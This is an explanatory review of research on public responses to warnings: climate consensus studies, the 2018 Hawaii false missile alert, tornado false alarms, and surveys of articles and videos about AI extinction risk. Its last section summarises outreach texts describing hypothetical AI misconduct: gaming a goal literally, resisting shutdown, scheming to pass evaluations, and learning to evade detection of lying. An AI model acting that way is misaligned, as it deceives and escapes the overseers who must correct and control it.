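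People who understood the mechanism better were somewhat more likely to accept that warming was happening. The correlation was 0.22, so differences in knowledge accounted for about 5% of the variation in acceptance. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about the climate have more reason to read about it.

### A 400-word explanation

To test whether knowledge changes belief, Ranney and Clark wrote a 400-word text that takes less than two minutes to read. They explain that sunlight reaches the Earth mostly as visible light, which passes through the atmosphere and warms the ground. The Earth then releases this energy as infrared light. Carbon dioxide, methane and other greenhouse gases absorb infrared light, so the energy may be absorbed and released many times before it reaches space. When people add more of these gases, the energy takes longer to escape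 and the Earth gets warmer. According to the text, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has risen by 40% and methane by 150% since about 1750.

The first test had 126 students in California and Texas, and a randomly chosen group of them explained global warming both before and after reading. None of the explanations written beforehand mentioned different types of light, but after reading, 59% of students correctly answered that the Earth emits infrared light. Two online experiments then followed readers for several days. Acceptance here is an average of answers to several questions about global warming:

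| Readers | Measure | Before | Straight after | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Berkeley students | Knowledge (0–9) | 3.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| | Acceptance (1–9) | 6.20 | 6.54 | 6.44 |
| 38 paid online participants | Knowledge (0–9) | 1.9 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| | Acceptance (1–9) | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The follow-up came after an average of four days for the students and five and a half for the online participants, 28 of whom returned. Knowledge rose by about 30% of the scale in both groups, but acceptance rose by only about 4%. Ranney and Clark prefer to measure the gain in acceptance as a share of the distance from people's starting point to complete agreement, which gives 12% for the students and 11% for the online participants.

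They also taught the mechanism to 63 high school students in three 15-minute lessons. After 34 days, acceptance had risen by 6% of the possible gain. Half the students had also learned six key statistics about the climate, while the others had learned unrelated statistics. Those who learned the climate statistics remembered more of the mechanism. They gained 0.8 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the others, who had forgotten about two thirds of what they had gained.

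These experiments were small, and every group in them received an explanation. Ranney and Clark compared the same people before and after, so answering the questions twice may have changed some answers. To check whether readers were just trying to please the researchers, they had some students skip the first round of questions, and they report no sign that readers were doing this. They also used one-tailed tests, as Kahan and his colleagues had with nanotechnology. For the Berkeley students' acceptance four days later, the one-tailed p-value was 0.05, and a two-tailed test would have given about 0.10.

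Another of their experiments suggests that people can also be persuaded without learning the mechanism. They asked 38 online participants to guess seven statistics and then told them the true values. For example, Glacier National Park had about 150 glaciers in 1850 and has 25 now. Acceptance rose from 6.4 to 6.8, at least as much as after the explanation. One of the statistics was that 97.5% of active climate researchers thought human emissions were very likely responsible for most of the recent warming, so these participants had read about expert agreement but not about infrared light. However, an earlier version of this experiment with Berkeley students found no such effect.

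Unexplained figures can also mislead people. When Berkeley students read two true but carefully selected statistics that seemed to contradict global warming, their acceptance of it fell from 6.5 to 6.2.

### The gateway belief model

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, describe how a statement about scientists could change opinion without any explanation of the science. Their gateway belief model has three steps:

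1. People read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Most had thought the figure was lower, so they raise their estimate of how many scientists agree.
2. Because they see more agreement, they become more convinced that climate change is happening and that humans are causing it. They also worry about it more.
3. These changes in belief and worry make them more willing to support action. In the model, the message has no other influence on support.

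The researchers tested this with 1,104 Americans. A control group saw no message about the scientists, while the rest saw the 97% figure in one of several forms, such as a sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor. Seeing the figure raised people's estimate of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points compared with the control group.

People's own opinions changed much less. For every point by which someone's estimate rose, belief that climate change is happening rose by 0.12 points on a 100-point scale, and belief that humans cause it rose by 0.15. A 12.8-point rise in the estimate therefore corresponds to increases of about 1.5 and 1.9 points. Combining all the paths in the model gives an increase of about 1.3 points in worry and only half a point in support for action.

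In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), Dan Kahan, who led the nanotechnology experiments, reanalysed the data. He objected that people who read the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs or their policy support. The original article reports larger changes, such as a 3.9-point rise in belief that climate change is happening, but these are averages for the whole sample, including people who saw no message.

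Both analyses can be correct. People who raised their estimate of scientific agreement the most also tended to change their own beliefs the most, and the model detects this even if the groups differ very little on average. But the researchers randomly assigned only the message, not how much each person's estimate changed. Someone who is easily persuaded might raise both answers, and the model would count the change in estimate as a cause of the change in belief.

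The dispute also affects how much of the rise in acceptance can be credited to Ranney and Clark's explanation. Acceptance rose by about 4% of the scale after people read it, almost exactly as much as belief rose in the consensus experiment. By the gateway model's figures, less than half of the rise in belief came from the consensus message. Nobody knows how much acceptance would have risen without the explanation.

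A much larger study has since supported the model. In *The gateway belief model*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019) repeated the experiment with a national sample of 6,301 Americans. They found that the message again changed participants' estimates of scientific agreement, and that participants' own attitudes changed as a result.

### Consensus messages in 27 countries

Most of this evidence came from the United States until researchers tested the message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) compares a control group with people who read about the 97% agreement, and gives the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The last column below converts each difference into the share of the message's readers who would score above the control group's average if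 the answers followed a bell curve. With no effect, that share would be 50%.

| Outcome | Difference (standard deviations) | Readers above the control average |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.10 | 54% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The data slightly favoured no effect on support for public action. Two earlier meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, had found a similar pattern. They put the effect at 0.56 on estimates of agreement and about 0.1 on personal beliefs and worry. One also found no effect of messages on policy support.

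The participants were mostly well-educated volunteers who, on average, already estimated scientific agreement at 85%, which left little room for correction. Those who had underestimated it more changed their answers more. The message might therefore have more effect on the general public, though its effects on belief would probably still not be large.

### The gloomy message in 63 countries

Warnings about AI extinction are meant to alarm people, whereas a consensus message is calm. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested a more frightening message along with ten other approaches. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the eleven or to a control group that read a passage of literature. The frightening message, which Global Plant Council's *New psychology study unearths ways to bolster global climate awareness*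 calls "gloom and doom", gave facts about the harm climate change does.

Its effect depended on what the researchers measured:

- **Belief and policy support.** The gloomy message changed average belief by no more than 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, and average policy support by no more than 2.6, because those were the largest effects of any approach. Making climate change feel closer to home did most for belief, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation did most for policy support.
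- **Sharing.** It increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other approach. The information was a fact about how eating less meat and dairy cuts emissions, so they were not passing on the warning itself.
- **Effort.** It reduced the amount of work people did to plant trees. Participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for certain combinations, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page they completed.

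Alarm seems to have encouraged people to do something that takes one click but not something tedious. However, the approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience with the survey rather than been put off by fear. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time taken, five approaches increased tree planting, including the consensus message but not the gloomy one.

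The averages also hide a difference between believers and sceptics. According to *Psychology study unearths ways to bolster global climate awareness and climate action* (2024), the gloomy message lowered policy support among sceptics, which is the clearest sign in the climate research that an alarming message can backfire. Average belief was already about 86 out of 100, so sceptics were a small part of the sample and had little effect on the overall result.

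None of the eleven approaches explained how greenhouse gases work, so the study cannot show whether sceptics would have reacted better to an explanation than to a list of harms.

### Whether knowledge divides people

One objection to explaining climate science is that it may only deepen the political divide. According to Skeptical Science, Kahan thinks that identity can keep people from accepting facts about the climate, as his theory of cultural cognition predicts. Part of the evidence is that people who know more about science in general are not reliably more worried about the climate.

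Ranney and Clark reply that such surveys measure the wrong knowledge. Someone can do well on a general science quiz without knowing what a greenhouse gas does, and almost nobody in their own surveys knew. When almost nobody knows the mechanism, surveys cannot show what would happen if people learned it. When Ranney and Clark taught it to online participants, conservatives' acceptance of climate change rose about as much as liberals' (the correlation between conservatism and the gain was −0.03).

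That result is encouraging, but with 38 people the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.3. Ranney and Clark also count a response as polarisation only when the same information moves people in opposite directions, not when it moves one side further than the other.

The evidence on consensus messages is stronger because the samples were larger. In the 2015 experiment, Republicans raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than Democrats did. In the 27-country test, people on the right and people with less trust in climate scientists also changed their estimates more, mainly because they had started further from the truth. Among participants who began with an estimate of 75%, those on the left were likely to raise it more than those on the right. Identity therefore still influenced how people responded to the message, but it didn't make the message backfire.

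### Why belief changes more than policy support

A second objection is that these small changes in belief have little effect on politics. Someone may accept that humans are warming the planet and still oppose a petrol tax because she cannot afford it, and telling her that 97% of scientists agree does not make the tax more affordable.

Van der Linden and colleagues answer that their participants saw a single short message, whereas a real campaign would repeat it through many trusted people. Small effects can also matter if a message is cheap enough to reach millions. But in the 27-country test, people who already knew the message responded to it less, so each repetition would probably achieve less than the one before. Repetition may still help people retain what they learned when opponents keep disputing the consensus.

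It is less clear whether explaining the mechanism would do more to get people to act. Three days after their lessons, Ranney and Clark's high school students reported stronger intentions to help the environment, averaging 6.2 out of 9, up from 5.7 before. These were only intentions, and again there was no comparison group without lessons. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that telling people the size of their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour.

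### Expert agreement about AI

The climate research counts against the strong claim that people won't believe a warning unless it is explained. People who read only that scientists agree become slightly more convinced, and most of Ranney and Clark's participants accepted global warming without knowing how it works. An explanation may still have a larger effect than a consensus message, since none of these studies randomly assigned people to an explanation, a consensus message or neither.

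Consensus messages depend on a settled expert consensus, which AI risk may lack. Almost all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, but AI scientists disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Even high agreement may not be enough. In the 27-country test, one version of the message added that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis. This made people no more worried than the 97% figure alone. The researchers suggest that 88% may be too low to convince people, because even a little apparent disagreement can weaken such a message. However, participants' guesses were already close to 88%.

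A consensus message also works only if people underestimate how much experts agree. If the public thought that 70% of AI scientists expected a catastrophe and the true figure were 40%, an accurate message might make people less worried. The statement on extinction risk that García Martínez showed to lawmakers avoids this problem because it lists names rather than giving a percentage. But it doesn't show how many equally qualified scientists would have refused to sign.

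People's belief that scientists agree is also easy to weaken. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes experiments in which people who read material from sceptical organisations, or news that gave sceptics disproportionate space, thought scientists agreed less. A journalist who gives both sides equal space on climate change misleads readers about the science, but quoting a scientist who rejects the danger of AI extinction is often fair reporting.

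Without a consensus to cite, people who warn about AI have more reason to explain the mechanism, but climate scientists have an advantage there too. Ranney and Clark argue that their explanation of global warming is persuasive partly because it has no serious rival, so anyone who denies global warming has to say which step is wrong. Scientists can measure how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light, whereas an explanation of how AI could cause human extinction includes steps about systems that do not exist yet. A well-informed critic can reject one of those steps without denying any established science.

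## Tornado warnings and the false missile alert in Hawaii

Participants in the climate experiments read about a slow danger and did not have to act on it. Disaster researchers study people who receive a warning of a sentence or two and may have only minutes to act. This research gives some idea of how people respond to a bare warning outside a survey.

### From hearing a warning to acting on it

Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reviewed the research for the Federal Emergency Management Agency. In the sequence that they and their successors describe, a person does the following:

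1. She hears the warning.
2. She understands it.
3. She believes it.
4. She decides that it applies to her.
5. She looks for confirmation.
6. She acts.

A woman whose phone warns her of a tornado may understand and believe the warning but expect the storm to pass north of her house. So she looks out of the window and rings a neighbour before going down to the basement. Some later versions of the model put confirmation before the fourth step. They also split the last step, because people first judge whether they need to act and then whether they can.

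The four meanings of dismissal correspond to failures at different steps. Someone who never sees a warning fails at the first step, and someone who thinks it is science fiction fails at the third. Mileti and Peek (2000) stress the later steps, arguing that people take shelter or leave largely because they believe they are in imminent danger and think the action makes sense in the circumstances.

Researchers call the search for confirmation "milling". The sociologists Turner and Killian used the word for people moving about in apparent disorder, and according to PreventionWeb, Mileti later applied it to how people seek and share information after a warning. Much of this now happens online. *Evolutionary Characteristics and Influencing Factors of Public Response Behaviors* reports that before Typhoon Ragasa struck China, people used comment sections mainly to ask for information, such as when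 the storm would make landfall and whether work would stop.

A person who phones her sister after being told to take shelter probably hasn't dismissed the warning, since she would have little reason to check it if she thought it absurd. But this milling takes time. Douvinet, Atmani and colleagues (2024), in *A new dataset on milling time and public perception*, tried to measure how much during a test of tsunami alerts on the French Mediterranean coast. They collected 9,446 answers to a questionnaire that asked, among other things, how long people would take to evacuate. The times people gave are guesses, since nobody had to leave.

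The experiments with AI headlines gave participants no opportunity for milling, so their ratings may differ from those they would have given after asking a friend or looking up what other scientists thought.

### The Hawaii alert of 13 January 2018

At 8:07 on a Saturday morning, people across Hawaii received an emergency alert on their phones, televisions and radios. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* gives the wording: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

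Wiley (2018) reconstructs how the false alert was sent in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, a report for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced drill by playing a recording to the officers on duty. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer, who later reported hearing only that sentence, believed the attack was real and sent the alert. The other officers understood that it was an exercise.

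The agency had no procedure for correcting a false alert. At 8:20 it announced on Facebook and Twitter that there was no threat, and the governor, who at first did not know his Twitter password, shared the announcement four minutes later. The agency did not send a correction through the alert system until 8:45, 38 minutes after the first message. A real missile might have arrived within 12 to 15 minutes.

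Gissing and Avci (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, collected media interviews with 207 people who had received the warning. Of these, 136 took protective action and 16 said they did nothing. Among those 16, seven thought nothing could be done, and two expected the missile to miss or the military to shoot it down. Only six said they didn't believe the alert, four because they had heard no sirens and two because they thought it was a joke or hoax.

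On these figures, hardly anyone dismissed the alert as false, although it contained no explanation. However, "protective action" is defined broadly enough here to include calling or texting other people. At most 70 of the 207 described trying to reach shelter, either in the building they were in or elsewhere. Journalists had also chosen whom to interview, and were probably less interested in people who ignored the alert.

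*'Death was not in the agenda for the day'* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019), a survey of residents, reports a similar response. According to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, most respondents looked for more information from news outlets, social media and the people around them instead of seeking shelter at once. So many people rang the emergency agency that some calls did not get through. This checking, known as milling, is common but not universal. Gissing and Avci estimate that 64 of their interviewees may not have tried to check the warning at all.

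News reports described panic. MPR News' *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency* (2018) describes parents huddling in bathtubs with their children and drivers abandoning their cars on a highway. But Jennifer Trivedi, a disaster researcher who began interviewing people in Hawaii two days after the alert, told the University of Delaware that almost nobody used the word "panic" and that the most common reaction was confusion. People did not know where to shelter or whether to fetch their children from school.

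Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019) found the same confusion when they sorted 14,530 tweets by theme in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*. In the 38 minutes before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, expressed fear and asked whether it was real. Not knowing what to do emerged as a theme only in the 38 minutes after it, along with blame and mistrust. One person described running around a hotel room with no idea how to shelter from a missile. Murthy and colleagues searched by keyword rather than location, so some of the tweets probably came from people outside Hawaii.

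Many people believed the message even though it was short. Of Gissing and Avci's interviewees, 36 said they had trusted it because of the tension between the United States and North Korea. North Korea had been testing missiles and making threats, and American officials had urged residents to prepare, so most people already knew who might attack them and with what.

This supports part of the claim about unexplained warnings, since the alert might have seemed like a hoax in a year without that news. But the news had taught people that a hostile state had missiles and talked of using them. They did not need to know how a missile works or how a crisis turns into a war. If AI is similar, evidence that the danger exists may do more to make a warning believable than a complete account of how the danger would unfold.

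### What a warning should contain

Mileti and Sorensen recommended that a warning give its source, the hazard, the place, the time and what people should do. An American tornado warning covers all five, whereas the Hawaii alert covered some of them badly:

| Element | Tornado warning | Hawaii alert |
|---|---|---|
| Source | National Weather Service | Not named |
| Hazard | Tornado, with its expected path | Ballistic missile |
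| Place | A defined area | Hawaii |
| Time | The period the warning covers | "Inbound", with no arrival time |
| What to do | Advice on taking shelter | "Seek immediate shelter", with no details |

Adding this information makes a message longer, but Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2017) found in *Milling and Public Warnings* that longer messages made people less inclined to search for and confirm information, which shortened the delay before they responded. The benefit presumably comes from telling people when the danger will arrive and where to go, which leaves them with fewer questions, so padding a message would not help.

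In *Tornado Warning Guidance and Graphics*, Sutton, Fischer and Wood divide advice into two kinds. One tells people what to do, and the other explains how and why doing it will reduce the harm. The second kind explains the remedy, but none of the five elements requires an explanation of how the hazard arises, and a tornado warning does not explain how a tornado forms.

People usually learn about a hazard before they receive a warning about it. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) concludes that people act more promptly the more they know about a hazard, how to protect themselves and how a warning might reach them. Advice in a warning matters most to people without that knowledge, who may be unable to protect themselves if the message leaves it out (Fischer, 2023). Many people in Hawaii lacked that knowledge. Officials had begun testing the warning system monthly,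 but few residents had ever practised for a missile attack.

### Crying wolf

After the correction, one Hawaii resident told MPR News that they would "have to think twice" before acting on another warning. Many forecasters fear this reaction, which they call the cry wolf effect. The evidence for it in Hawaii is mixed. Some of DeYoung and colleagues' respondents no longer trusted their local government to handle an emergency, but respondents said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. The false alert may therefore have damaged trust in missile warnings the most.

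UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert* reports that the false alarm also caused lasting anxiety for many people, based on researchers' analysis of 1.2 million tweets from 14,830 people in Hawaii. *Level of Emergency Preparedness Before and After a False Missile Alert* (Qureshi, Glauberman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 209 Oahu residents, found that more anxious respondents were more likely to make and practise an emergency plan afterwards. The survey used a convenience sample, and cautious people may be both more anxious and better prepared.

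Tornadoes are a better test because American forecasters issue so many false alarms. The false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows, is about 75% nationally. If people stopped responding after repeated false alarms, as the villagers in the fable do, hardly anyone would still take shelter.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter compared tornado casualties from 1986 onwards in parts of the country with different false alarm ratios. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, even after the economists accounted for how frequent and strong tornadoes were and how much notice people got. A later review of their work puts the increase in casualties at 29% to 40% in regions with high ratios, but does not define a high ratio.

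Casualties are a serious outcome, and counting them doesn't rely on people remembering what they did or guessing what they would do. But the analysis does not show whether the victims had ignored a warning, and regional differences that the economists did not measure could explain part of the result.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within a month of one of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. People were less likely to have taken protective action in counties with a higher actual false alarm ratio, which fits the cry wolf claim. But a county's actual ratio did not predict how common people there thought false alarms were.

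That combination is odd, because false alarms should put people off only if they notice them. People may respond to a general sense that warnings tend to be false alarms, which a rating from 1 to 10 doesn't capture. Or the link with action may be partly coincidental. Trainor and colleagues measured the ratio by county, so their 804 interviews contained at most 17 different ratios, and those counties also had very different storms. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and almost a third of the participants were over 65.

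Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that the actual local false alarm ratio predicted neither people's estimates of it nor whether they took protective action. They ran four online surveys in 2016 with 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States, including people in mobile homes, who are killed by tornadoes more often. However, the average ratio was about 87%, and roughly 30% of participants lived in counties where no tornado had followed any warning in five years. The surveys therefore show little about how people would respond if most warnings were correct.

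They found that people who thought false alarms were more frequent were more likely to take protective action, the reverse of what the fable predicts. People who thought alerts were more accurate were also more likely to act. Since those two opinions would be expected to have opposite effects, the most likely explanation is that some people pay more attention to the weather, and so notice more false alarms but also take more care.

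Other studies also disagree. Lim and colleagues cite one in which lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly change compliance with winter weather warnings, and another in which people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter. A third found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service, and with it people's intention to respond to future warnings. Forecasters cannot easily avoid both errors. If they wait for stronger evidence, they issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give people less time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The studies suggest that false alarms may reduce compliance somewhat, but not that people stop heeding warnings.

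### Why people miscount false alarms

The National Weather Service does not tell the public when a warning was false, or regularly publicise its false alarm ratio. People have to judge from what they see, which is only a small part of the area a warning covers. If a tornado destroys a barn ten miles away, the warning officially counts as correct, but a family that spent half an hour in the basement while the weather outside stayed calm may remember it as a false alarm.

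People also define "false alarm" differently. When Trainor and colleagues asked what it meant, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, which is close to the official meaning. Another 35% described a warning issued without good cause, which some attributed to mistakes and others to lying, and 8.5% could not say. People who thought of false alarms as unjustified warnings tended to think they happened more often, although the correlation was weak (0.15). People who trusted their local weather forecasters thought false alarms were rarer.

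### A danger with no date

The Weather Service can call a tornado warning false once the period it covers has ended. A warning that AI could cause human extinction usually covers no set period, so nobody can say when it has failed. The people who gave that warning in 2023 would say they never predicted a catastrophe by 2026, but listeners may still hold it against them that three years have passed without one. If people judge AI warnings as they judge tornado warnings, those who already think the speakers are dishonest will be the most likely to react this way.

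People can stop believing a warning while they wait for the danger, even when they have been told when to expect it. Black and Ashley (2011) describe earlier findings that tornado warnings up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced casualties, while warnings with longer notice were associated with more deaths than no warning at all, possibly because people decide it was a false alarm when no tornado soon appears. The 15-minute figure does not apply to AI, which people do not expect to develop within minutes, but a warning about the coming decades gives them far longer to decide it was a false alarm.

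People's search for confirmation should apply better to AI warnings. DeYoung found that people in Hawaii wanted several cues before they trusted the alert, and she recommends sending warnings through more than one channel. For AI, this favours warnings from several independent sources over one source repeated many times. But people can quickly check a tornado warning by looking at the sky or listening for a siren, while those who check a warning about AI will find scientists who disagree, neighbours going to work as usual and chatbots that are still helpful. They may never decide whether to believe the warning, and a pollster could mistake their uncertainty for indifference.

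The hardest part of an AI warning to supply is advice on what to do. In a tornado, a person can go to a basement without waiting for anyone else, and can practise doing so. No comparable step protects one household from an AI catastrophe, and nobody knows what people would practise in a drill. The 2023 statement on extinction risk included no action for readers to take. Advice would have to concern political action instead, and its effect would depend on whether people think such action can work.

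## Articles, videos and a public lecture that explain AI extinction risk

Few people know how an AI system could cause human extinction, so a warning about it needs more explanation than a tornado warning does. Some campaigners and researchers have tried to explain the risk and then measured whether people's views changed. Their studies are small, and most were run by people who want the public to worry more, but they are the most direct evidence on whether explanations make people take AI risk more seriously.

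### Ten articles and videos in December 2022

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to reduce existential risks by informing the public, ran the earliest of these tests. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes ten surveys of 50 people each. The participants were American and Dutch adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They answered the same questions before and after reading one article or watching one video.

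Three of the items were videos: one of Elon Musk, one by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and a CNN report whose headline gave Stephen Hawking's view that AI could end the human race. The other seven were articles from CNBC, Salon, Vox, the Washington Post and two Dutch newspapers, AD and Trouw. Vox promised to explain the case in 500 words, while AD's headline gave only a former Google executive's warning of the dangers. The surveys therefore seem to have mixed explanations with items closer to bare warnings.

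Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, from most to least probable. The Observatory counted someone as more aware if they added AI to the list afterwards or moved it up. On average 40% did so, ranging from 26% to 64% across the ten items. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction in that time rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

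Asking people to list three dangers can overstate a video's effect on their beliefs. Someone who has just watched a video about AI will have AI in mind, and may list it without believing in the danger any more than before. Even so, most participants did not move AI up their lists.

The Observatory also counted how many people raised their percentage estimates, and treated a lower estimate as no effect. Vasco Grilo objected in a comment on Otto's post that this hides any negative effects and ignores the size of the change. If 20 people in a survey of 50 raised their estimates and 15 lowered them, the method would give a 40% success rate. Otto replied that the full paper also gives average changes. The rise from 13.5% to 20.3% is one of these, so it includes people who became less worried.

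Another commenter, Peter Wildeford, warned that Prolific's participants are unusually liberal and well educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. This could inflate the results, because people with a bachelor's degree changed their estimates by about three points more than others. The surveys also had no comparison group, which is a more serious weakness.

### Videos, speakers and length

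Videos raised estimates by about 4.8 points more than articles did. But there were only three videos, all in English and involving famous people, while three of the seven articles came from Dutch newspapers. The country or the speaker could explain some of the difference.

The CNN video did particularly well. One commenter attributed this to Hawking's reputation as a genius. Jakub Kraus replied that the CNBC article was mostly about Hawking and had an unremarkable effect, whereas most of the CNN video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker and author. If Kraus is right, Barrat's fluent interview of over four minutes had more effect than Hawking's fame. That would suggest that explanation persuades people more than authority does, but Kraus credited Barrat's smooth delivery. Each item also had only 50 participants, so a share of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage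 points.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, and added a question about how concerned they were, from 0 to 10. These are approximate results:

| Item | Added AI to their list or moved it up | Rise in average estimate (points) | Rise in average concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI from going rogue | 52% | 8 | 1.5 |
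| CNN, Stuart Russell on a pause | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a pause | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | 30–48% | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article, on an AI "godfather's" fears | 30% | 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video, on the White House's response | 30% | 8 | 0.7 |

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more. Over 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time, compared with 55% for the Fox News article and 62% for the video. But Time published both the item with the largest rise in estimated risk and one of the two with the smallest, so trust in the outlet cannot explain all the differences. The items also differed in content, and a report on the White House's response may contain little about the danger itself. Most participants had voted for Biden,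 and Biden voters tend to distrust Fox News. Among conservatives, the same two items might have done better than the rest.

Longer articles tended to change more people's lists, and videos showed a weaker version of the same pattern. This may be because longer articles can explain more, or because they keep readers thinking about AI for longer. However, the Washington Post's article was about as long as Salon's and changed far fewer people's lists, and the Observatory says it needs more data.

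According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, the share of participants who wanted AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more capable than GPT-4 for at least six months also rose, from 24% to 39%. It was highest, at 54%, after the CNN and CNBC items. Both items argued for a pause, so their viewers may have accepted the policy argument without changing their view of extinction.

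When a reader asked whether such a small sample was enough, the Observatory answered that it was enough to detect large changes. That answer is fair for the average across all the items, but less convincing for comparisons between two items with 50 people each.

### The share who name AI unprompted

In December 2022, 6.9% of people named AI unprompted in the lists they wrote before seeing an article or video. Four months later, after ChatGPT had become famous, 12.3% did. This is an increase of 78%. The Existential Risk Observatory reports it as growth of 178%, which is the later figure as a percentage of the earlier one.

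Otto reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that the share of Americans aware of the risk rose from 15% in April 2024 to 24% in December 2025. The Existential Risk Observatory has since recorded 34% in 2026. It calls its method rough because some participants give inconsistent answers or do not take the question seriously. The 2022 figure also included Dutch people, while the later surveys covered only Americans.

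These low early figures don't settle whether science fiction made the danger from AI harder to believe. Almost everyone in 2022 had heard of films in which machines turn on humanity, yet more than nine in ten left AI off a list of three likely causes of extinction. Science fiction would have had that effect if they left AI off because they found such films absurd, but they may not have thought of the films at all.

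### How long the change might last

Neither round of surveys included a follow-up, so nobody knows how many people kept their new views. Otto, citing earlier research, writes that about half of such effects tend to last. That figure probably comes from studies of newspaper opinion pieces, since an older post by the Existential Risk Observatory uses it to describe their effects.

*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) tested five op-eds in two randomised experiments. Readers' opinions on the issue moved by 10 to 20 percentage points, and some of that change remained after a month, roughly half according to the Cato Institute. For example, an op-ed about veterans raised agreement with its authors by 28 points at first, and the effect was 14 points a month later.

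If the effect of explaining AI risk fades at the same rate, a 6.8-point rise in estimated risk would shrink to about 3.4 points within a month. But the opinion pieces argued for policies, and readers may remember that they favour a policy more easily than what chance they gave to human extinction. News about AI could also strengthen the effect or eliminate it.

### Four short texts

Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, describes a pilot study that compared different arguments. Noah Wilson had often discussed AI risk with friends and family, and many of them thought it sounded like far-fetched science fiction. He came to believe that sceptics do not so much disagree with the argument as lack an understanding of it, which is close to the claim about unexplained warnings. He then randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four texts:

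- **Expert views.** This text names well-known people who have called for a pause in AI development. It adds that most respondents in a survey of 2,700 AI researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5% or more.
- **Literal goals.** People give an AI system a goal, and it pursues what they asked for instead of what they meant. An AI that was supposed to avoid losing at Tetris, for instance, paused the game for ever. A much more capable system designing a power station might try to get more computing power, or to stop people from switching it off, because either would help it finish the job.
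- **The eight-year-old.** A child inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are honest, some only want to please, and some are schemers who hide their plans. The child can judge them only by how they behave in the interview. Developers are in a similar position, because they select AI systems by their performance and cannot see what produces it.
- **Gradual loss of control.** In this story, companies train their AI systems to stop stealing and lying whenever they notice it. Some systems learn to avoid being caught instead. Businesses and governments still hand over more decisions, because those that refuse fall behind, until nobody can take control back.

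Afterwards, participants said whether the reading had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Wilson scored their answers from −1 for "less concerned" to 3 for "much more concerned".

| Text | Average time | Moderately or much more concerned | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert views | 1 min 37 s | 48% | 1.52 |
| Literal goals | 3 min 5 s | 40% | 1.24 |
| The eight-year-old | 3 min 11 s | 52% | 1.36 |
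| Gradual loss of control | 4 min 11 s | 68% | 1.88 |

Wilson highlights the 52% among readers of the eight-year-old analogy, or 13 of 25 people. Across all four texts, 79% said they were at least slightly more concerned, and 2% said they were less concerned.

These figures are weak evidence that anyone's concern rose. Wilson didn't ask participants how concerned they were before they read the text, so they had to judge the change from memory. Someone who was already fairly worried may notice the worry more after reading about AI for three minutes, and report an increase. The answer options also included three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less concerned", which suggested what Wilson expected. Twenty of the participants were his friends and relatives, whom he thanks for putting up with months of talk about AI risk.

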